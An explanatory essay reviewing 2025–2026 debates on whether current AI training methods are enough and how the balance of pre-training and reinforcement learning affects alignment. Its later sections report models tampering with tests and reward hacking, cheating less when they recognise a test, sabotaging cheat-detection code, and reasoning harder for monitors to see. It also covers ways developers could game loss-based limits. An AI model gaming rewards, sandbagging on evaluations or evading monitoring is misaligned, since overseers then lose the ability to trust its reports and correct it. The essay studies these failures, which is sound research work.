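A model that trains on checkable tasks and becomes equally good at tasks that need judgement would be evidence against his main premise. METR added a few tasks that need judgement in November 2026. In one, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations good enough to use. But they rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had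 been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Results from real work are uneven too. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did much better at checking training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

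In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research to estimate time horizons at 80% success. His estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Those extrapolations infer the models' horizons from their ECI scores instead of measuring them directly, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses.

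Agents do better on benchmarks than in ordinary work, but the cause is less clear. An agent might fail because it generalises badly, or because nobody told it something that every colleague on the project knows. If Kaplan is correct that better methods now drive most of the growth in capability, Sutskever was right at least about the importance of research. So far, though, those methods have improved the existing training pipeline rather than replacing it.

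### Silver and Sutton: learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people can't take AI far beyond what people already know. They also think that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong model. Their alternative is data that an agent generates by acting, which can keep getting better as the agent does.

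Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Silver and Sutton want to extend this beyond mathematics in several ways:

- An agent would learn from one stream of experience lasting months or years, not from separate short conversations.
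- It would act through computers, instruments and robots as well as through text.
- Its rewards would come from the consequences of its actions, such as exam results or a patient's resting heart rate, instead of an expert's opinion of whether an action looks good.
- It could develop ways of reasoning that don't imitate human language.

A single measured quantity would make a poor goal, so they suggest a neural network that combines several into a reward, based on what the user wants. For someone who asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would then be used to correct the reward.

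Slow feedback remains a problem. Silver and Sutton mention carbon dioxide levels as a reward for an agent that works on global warming, but this reward would take years to arrive and would depend on much besides the agent's actions. Each reward already provides little information in long software tasks, and it would provide far less here.

Their argument would look weaker if models kept improving mainly from human text, or if learning from experience worked only in closed settings such as games and formal proofs. By December 2026, companies had moved a long way in the recommended direction, since in RL a model learns from its own attempts. But companies had adopted only part of the proposal, because most of those attempts are separate exercises in environments that developers built, and the learning ends before release. The claim that progress from human data was "demonstrably slowing" has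 held up less well, given how fast OpenAI's loss fell in 2026, although synthetic data may account for some of that drop.

Sutton rejects synthetic data as a solution, calling it "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about their new company, Oak Lab. He and Javed base this on what they call the big world hypothesis: the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that every model of it is a rough approximation and has to keep changing as the agent meets new parts of the world. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. Human experts would have to work out what its synthetic data should contain before anyone could produce useful data, but the drone wouldn't need those experts if it learned from its own flights.

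The interviewer replied that self-driving cars train successfully in simulation. Javed answered that engineers have to keep correcting the simulator whenever it differs from the road, and that the agent should make these corrections itself. His point about the human work involved is fair, but it doesn't make synthetic data a mistake for mathematics or code, where a program can check a model's output.

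### LeCun: predicting representations instead of tokens

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to next-token prediction itself. He set out his alternative in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He argues that many details of the world are both unpredictable and unimportant. For example, nobody can predict how each leaf will move in a video of a car on a tree-lined road, and a model that tries will waste capacity.

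His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) therefore makes its predictions in a more abstract form. One network turns the visible part of a scene, x, into a list of numbers that represents it, and another does the same for the missing part, y. A third network, the predictor, tries to get from one representation to the other:

loss = (distance between predictor(representation of x) and representation of y)²

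The representation of y can leave out the leaves and keep the car. If both encoders output the same numbers for every input, the loss is zero even though the model has learned nothing, so JEPA training needs some extra rule to prevent this.

LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time, for the same reason that long answers rarely pass an exact-match test. If each token had a 0.1% chance of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of 10,000 tokens would stay correct only about 0.005% of the time. But reasoning models can notice an error and go back, and they now often get answers of this length right, so the assumption that errors are irrecoverable must be wrong for them.

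That is evidence against the claim that language models face this limit, but not against JEPA as a way to learn from video. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from over a million hours of video, then from under 62 hours of robot recordings, and could plan simple movements for robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories. A proper test would compare JEPA with token-predicting models that use the same data and compute, on physical tasks that neither has practised.

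The blog post *Is Pre-training Hitting a Wall?* similarly argues that next-token prediction suits language but not spatial relations, causes or planning, so models fill the gaps with accidental correlations. It also argues that a new architecture is unlikely to fix this, because every alternative has its own weaknesses. For example, it describes energy-based models, the broader family to which LeCun assigns JEPA, as intractable to train at scale. The post offers no experiments, and METR's longer tasks would be hard to complete without some planning.

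### Learning on the job

Patel's objection is easier to test. In his interview with Sutskever, he points out that a researcher can learn from a mentor by seeing the mentor's code and hearing how they think, without anyone writing a series of exercises with verifiable rewards. Teaching a model the same thing takes a custom training process, and the finished model won't pick up the next lesson by itself. Sutskever agrees that this matters, and imagines a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns each job by doing it.

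Researchers call this continual learning, and the main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. Training on new material changes parameters that older skills also depend on. A model with just two parameters is enough to show it. Suppose the model answers an old question by computing w₁ + w₂, which should equal 2, and a new question by w₁ alone, which should equal 3:

| Training | w₁ | w₂ | Old answer (should be 2) | New answer (should be 3) |
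|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old question only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Then new question only | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Both together | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The model has enough capacity for both answers, but it loses the old one because nothing in the new training makes it adjust w₂. Mixing in old examples solves this. Song and colleagues' unified training mixes them in during RL, and may be a start towards models that learn more easily later. But a model that learned every day would need to retrain on a sample of everything it might forget.

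Sutton says that forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he helped develop. It keeps resetting a few little-used units so that the network stays able to learn. But it mainly addresses networks' gradual loss of the ability to learn anything new, which is a different problem from forgetting. Curing forgetting in a model with a trillion parameters would take much more work.

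Developers can avoid the problem by leaving the parameters alone and putting new information into the context. This works well for a document or a set of instructions. But an agent that reads and writes 50,000 tokens an hour would fill a million-token context in 20 hours, and would go through 100 million tokens in a working year of 2,000 hours. In a standard model, the computation needed for each new token also grows with the length of the context.

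Written notes take fewer resources. An agent can record that a client wants invoices on Fridays and read the note next week. But it can't easily write down a skill, such as a feel for which experiments are worth running, and it has to know which note to look for. Someone who read a predecessor's excellent notes would still be worse at the job for a while. A sufficiently good in-context learner might still get most of the benefit, but nobody knows how much it would miss.

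*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares current models to a person with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past and the present moment but can't form new long-term memories. In a standard model, attention responds to every new token, while the feed-forward layers, which hold much of the model's long-term knowledge, never change after training. The researchers, from Google, tried to build something in between by replacing the feed-forward layers with a "continuum memory system" of several blocks that update at different rates. To use made-up numbers, one block might change every 100 tokens, another every 10,000 and another every million. The fast block adapts and forgets quickly, but the model can recover part of what that block loses if a slower one still holds it.

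Their model, Hope, combines this memory with a component that learns how to update itself. They tested it on learning a new language, adding new categories to a classifier over time and answering questions about a new collection of text, as well as on long contexts and ordinary language modelling. They report promising results and describe the designs as proofs of concept. The tests are well chosen but far simpler than holding a job for several months, which is what Patel has in mind.

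His argument would fail if a model became steadily better at a particular job without a new training run, or if long contexts and notes made continual learning unnecessary. Neither had clearly happened by December 2026. But models with fixed parameters became much more useful over the year, so the lack of continual learning has so far held progress back less than one might have expected.

### The case that present methods are enough

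In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic, a company that builds coding models, takes the opposing view that pre-training, RL on agentic tasks and long context are enough to build superhuman coding agents and automate AI research. Magic reports that its base model matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about 50 times less compute, at a cost of around $0.5 million. It also reports that a run ten times larger did better than every open base model Magic tested.

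Magic measured this by loss on private code, recent research papers and unpublished mathematics problems, and calculated loss per byte so that different tokenizers wouldn't distort the comparison. The gain came from dozens of changes to the architecture, optimiser, training objective and data. Magic also gave less weight to subjects such as local news and sport, so the figure of 50 doesn't apply to everything a general model learns. If the result holds up, the pipeline was very inefficient and ordinary engineering removed much of the waste. The result doesn't show whether the recipe is sufficient to produce a superhuman coding agent, because a model can have a low loss without being one.

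Other developers are less certain. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), three of them discussed which technical obstacles could most plausibly prevent superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge, of Zyphra, described a future in which models master everything that people turn into a benchmark or a training environment, but never generalise beyond it or learn continually. He thinks this is unlikely, because RL already produces some generalisation. John Schulman, of Thinking Machines, expects each new model to catch up with people in some areas, while its weakest areas continue to limit what it can do. For example, a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher a hundred times more productive.

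Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, asked how far the current training recipe is from the best learner that could run on a chip. This seems like the right question, and AI agents trained with the current recipe might help answer it. If they can do enough of the research, they could find a better way of learning even if they can't learn that way themselves.

There is some evidence that AI is speeding up research. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would stop that contribution from growing. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most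 of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Finding a new kind of learning also takes more than running experiments quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company now has an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue.

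## How does the balance between pre-training and reinforcement learning affect alignment?

Alignment means getting a model to act as its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Nobody has yet shown which balance of pre-training and reinforcement learning (RL) gives the best-aligned models. The question became practical in late 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits tied to pre-training loss and Anthropic's chief science officer replied that such limits could make models less safe.

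### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures as a first step towards shared safety standards. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and to stay within each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

Pachocki chose loss because it is a broad measure with no ceiling, may give early warning, and is available before RL begins. Measuring a model before RL matters for safety because, according to 机器之心, he considers RL potentially risky. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz also prefers to base a limit on loss rather than training compute, since a compute limit would miss improvements in method.

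The post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces Pachocki's warning in full. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's unreleased model was at 0.732 in November. If loss kept falling at METR's fast rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four, so a limit in that range would take effect very soon. But nobody can reliably predict abilities from loss, so there is little evidence for setting the limit there rather than somewhat higher or lower.

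According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki acknowledges that loss is hard to compare across companies, doesn't show which safety tests to run, has an unknown minimum and leaves out progress after pre-training. Larsen and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, think a third party could solve the comparison problem fairly easily with a shared test set. The omission of progress after pre-training is more serious, and it is also Kaplan's first objection.

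### What a limit on loss would miss

Kaplan objects that a limit on loss would ignore gains from RL, and so could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Ivanov concludes from his estimate for open models that a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, if the estimate also applied to the leading companies. The estimate might not hold under a cap, because companies would presumably move staff and compute into the main remaining ways to improve, RL and test-time compute. Larsen and colleagues think existing base models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build stronger systems despite the cap.

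Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make loss look worse at almost no cost. 机器之心 lists some of the ways he describes:

- changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pre-training
- adding other training objectives, or replacing next-token prediction with a method such as text diffusion
- leaving the model poorly matched to the format of the test data

None of these has to weaken the model after RL. Customers don't pay for low pre-training loss, so a company loses nothing by raising it. To lower a score on a general capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie.

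Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so its average loss is infinite. A subtler version could be enough to get under a limit. If a model gave one token in 500 a probability of one in a million, but was otherwise as good as OpenAI's unreleased model, its average loss would be about 0.026 higher than the unreleased model's. That would hide most of the gap between the unreleased model and GPT-6.2 Astra.

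Auditors could read the training code and data, or briefly train the model further to see whether its loss drops suspiciously fast. But some cases would be hard to judge because a company might have good technical reasons to change its tokenizer or train a model to predict several tokens at once. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thinks most other plausible measures would be even easier to game.

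A cap also wouldn't stop companies from discovering better training methods and saving them for later, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. If the cap ended, or a company broke it, the unused methods could produce a rapid jump in capability, and another developer could steal them in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues still support the cap, because the delay gives time for safety work and companies could amend a weak standard later. They would also like the cap to cover research on training methods.

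Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also supports giving independent evaluators employee-like access to test models before release. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) notes that this would fit a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which a company would wait before using a new frontier model to develop stronger AI. These additions address the first two objections better than refining the loss measure would, though capability tests are less reliable when a model can recognise them.

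### Would a cap push developers towards riskier training?

Kaplan's third objection is about alignment. If a cap covered only pre-training, developers would probably use smaller, cheaper base models and train them much more heavily with RL. They could also move next-token prediction into the RL stage, where the cap might not count it. Merged training would make the cap harder to enforce because pre-training would have no clear end.

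He thinks that stronger base models generalise better from alignment training, and offers results from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training in the same batch. Higher scores mean more misaligned behaviour:

| Model, from smallest to largest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

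The score falls by 16% from Haiku to Fable. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better only during the test.

An outside experiment gives some reason to worry about this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a honeypot, a task built to tempt them into cheating, and tested the effect of adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7% but barely affected Fable 5.1's, which went from 57% to 53%. On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, but it still cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with an exploitable flaw. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls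 it very tentative, and the comparison with the added sentence used only one environment.

Test awareness in Fable alone can't explain the whole trend, since about three-quarters of the fall in misalignment scores comes between Haiku and Opus. A bigger problem is that the audit doesn't test the choice a developer would face under a cap, between a large base model with moderate RL and a small one with heavy RL, both aimed at the same capability. It compares larger and smaller base models after similar post-training, so the larger ones are also more capable.

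The smaller base model also has the advantage of being easier to monitor, provided that its written reasoning reflects what it is doing. A stronger base model can do more without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning see less of how it reached a decision. Kaplan acknowledges this drawback but replies that better pre-training also improves the models that do the monitoring. He concludes that capping pre-training while leaving RL unrestricted would be riskier overall. He may be right, but the audit doesn't measure how easy the models are to monitor, so it can't settle the trade-off.

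### How a flawed reward teaches a model to seek a high score

The main argument against heavy RL is that rewards contain mistakes. An RL environment contains a task and a way to score it, and the score never captures exactly what the developer wants. Suppose a model is rewarded when the software it repairs passes the tests. It tampers with the tests in 5% of its attempts, and 90% of those attempts pass, compared with 30% of its honest repairs.

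Suppose, for simplicity, that each round of training scales the frequency of each kind of attempt in proportion to its pass rate. The ratio of tampering to honest attempts then triples every round, and over four rounds tampering rises from 5% of attempts to 14%, 32%, 59% and 81%. The overall pass rate rises from 33% to 79%, even though the model is no better at repairing software. A developer who watches only the reward would think the training run had succeeded. RL can strengthen sound reasoning by the same process.

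The model may also learn something more general than one trick, such as looking for whatever produces a high score. Researchers at Anthropic documented a case in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL on real programming environments that they knew were vulnerable. One trick was to end a program early with an exit code that signals success, so the tests appeared to pass.

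Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on unrelated tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations but left some of the misbehaviour in agentic tasks. Telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. It still cheated, but the wider misalignment mostly disappeared. The same RL had very different effects under different instructions, so the amount of RL isn't the only thing that matters. However, the experiment made cheating unusually easy to discover, so it doesn't show how often such misalignment arises in normal training.

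Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, and 凤凰网 reports evidence from the company that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This supports Kaplan's concern about heavier RL. But better pre-training doesn't fix a bad reward, and a more capable model may find flaws in it that a weaker one would miss.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which parts of training make a bad trait more common. Apollo developed the framework with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and tested it on several RL pipelines. Apollo wants measurements to replace arguments about how RL changes models, so that developers can correct the cause of a bad trait.

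### Starting alignment during pre-training

Some researchers want to begin alignment before RL, because a model that first learns undesirable behaviour from its training text then has to unlearn it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues compared five ways to do this on small models. They tried to reduce toxic text, personal information and badly formatted Python code, using automatic classifiers and rules in place of human judgements.

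The best method, conditional training, keeps bad text in the training data. A scoring program labels each passage as good or bad, and the model learns to predict the passage after seeing its label. Users then start their prompts with the "good" label. This lets the model learn facts and grammar from bad passages without reproducing their style by default.

Conditional training reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten and largely preserved the models' other abilities. It also worked much better than ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback. However, the models were tiny by current standards, and the study predates large-scale RL for reasoning. A model that avoids toxic words can still pursue a harmful goal.

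*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea more broadly by filtering web text for safety, rewriting some harmful material to add context, including examples of refusals and labelling unsafe passages. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss of performance on general tasks. The advantage persisted after further fine-tuning on harmless data, which can undo safety training added at the end. These results are useful evidence about refusing harmful requests, but an agent tampering with its own tests is a different kind of failure.

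*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models learn how to behave partly from what people write about AI. The researchers pre-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about aligned and misaligned AI, then gave them scenarios where they could choose an aligned or a misaligned action. Extra synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%, while extra documents about misaligned AI raised it.

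The effect shrank after post-training but didn't disappear, so it was more than a temporary change in the base model's style. However, the post-training was far lighter than a frontier company's RL, and choosing an answer in a written scenario is easier than resisting a flawed reward over thousands of attempts.

### Redesigning training for safety

These experiments give developers a good reason to add alignment data before post-training, which they can do within the existing stages. Filtering or labelling a whole pre-training collection takes effort, but it doesn't require a new training algorithm or a different division of compute. If later RL weakens the effect, developers could mix some of the same data into the RL stage, as Song and colleagues did to preserve general knowledge, though nobody has shown that this would preserve alignment too.

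The case for moving compute from RL back to pre-training is weaker. RL has produced some of the largest gains in capability, and companies will be reluctant to give those up because of four audit scores. Repairing rewards and testing for cheating in unfamiliar tasks address the documented failures more directly. Still, a developer that finds flaws in its environments faster than it can fix them has good reason to slow its RL until it catches up.
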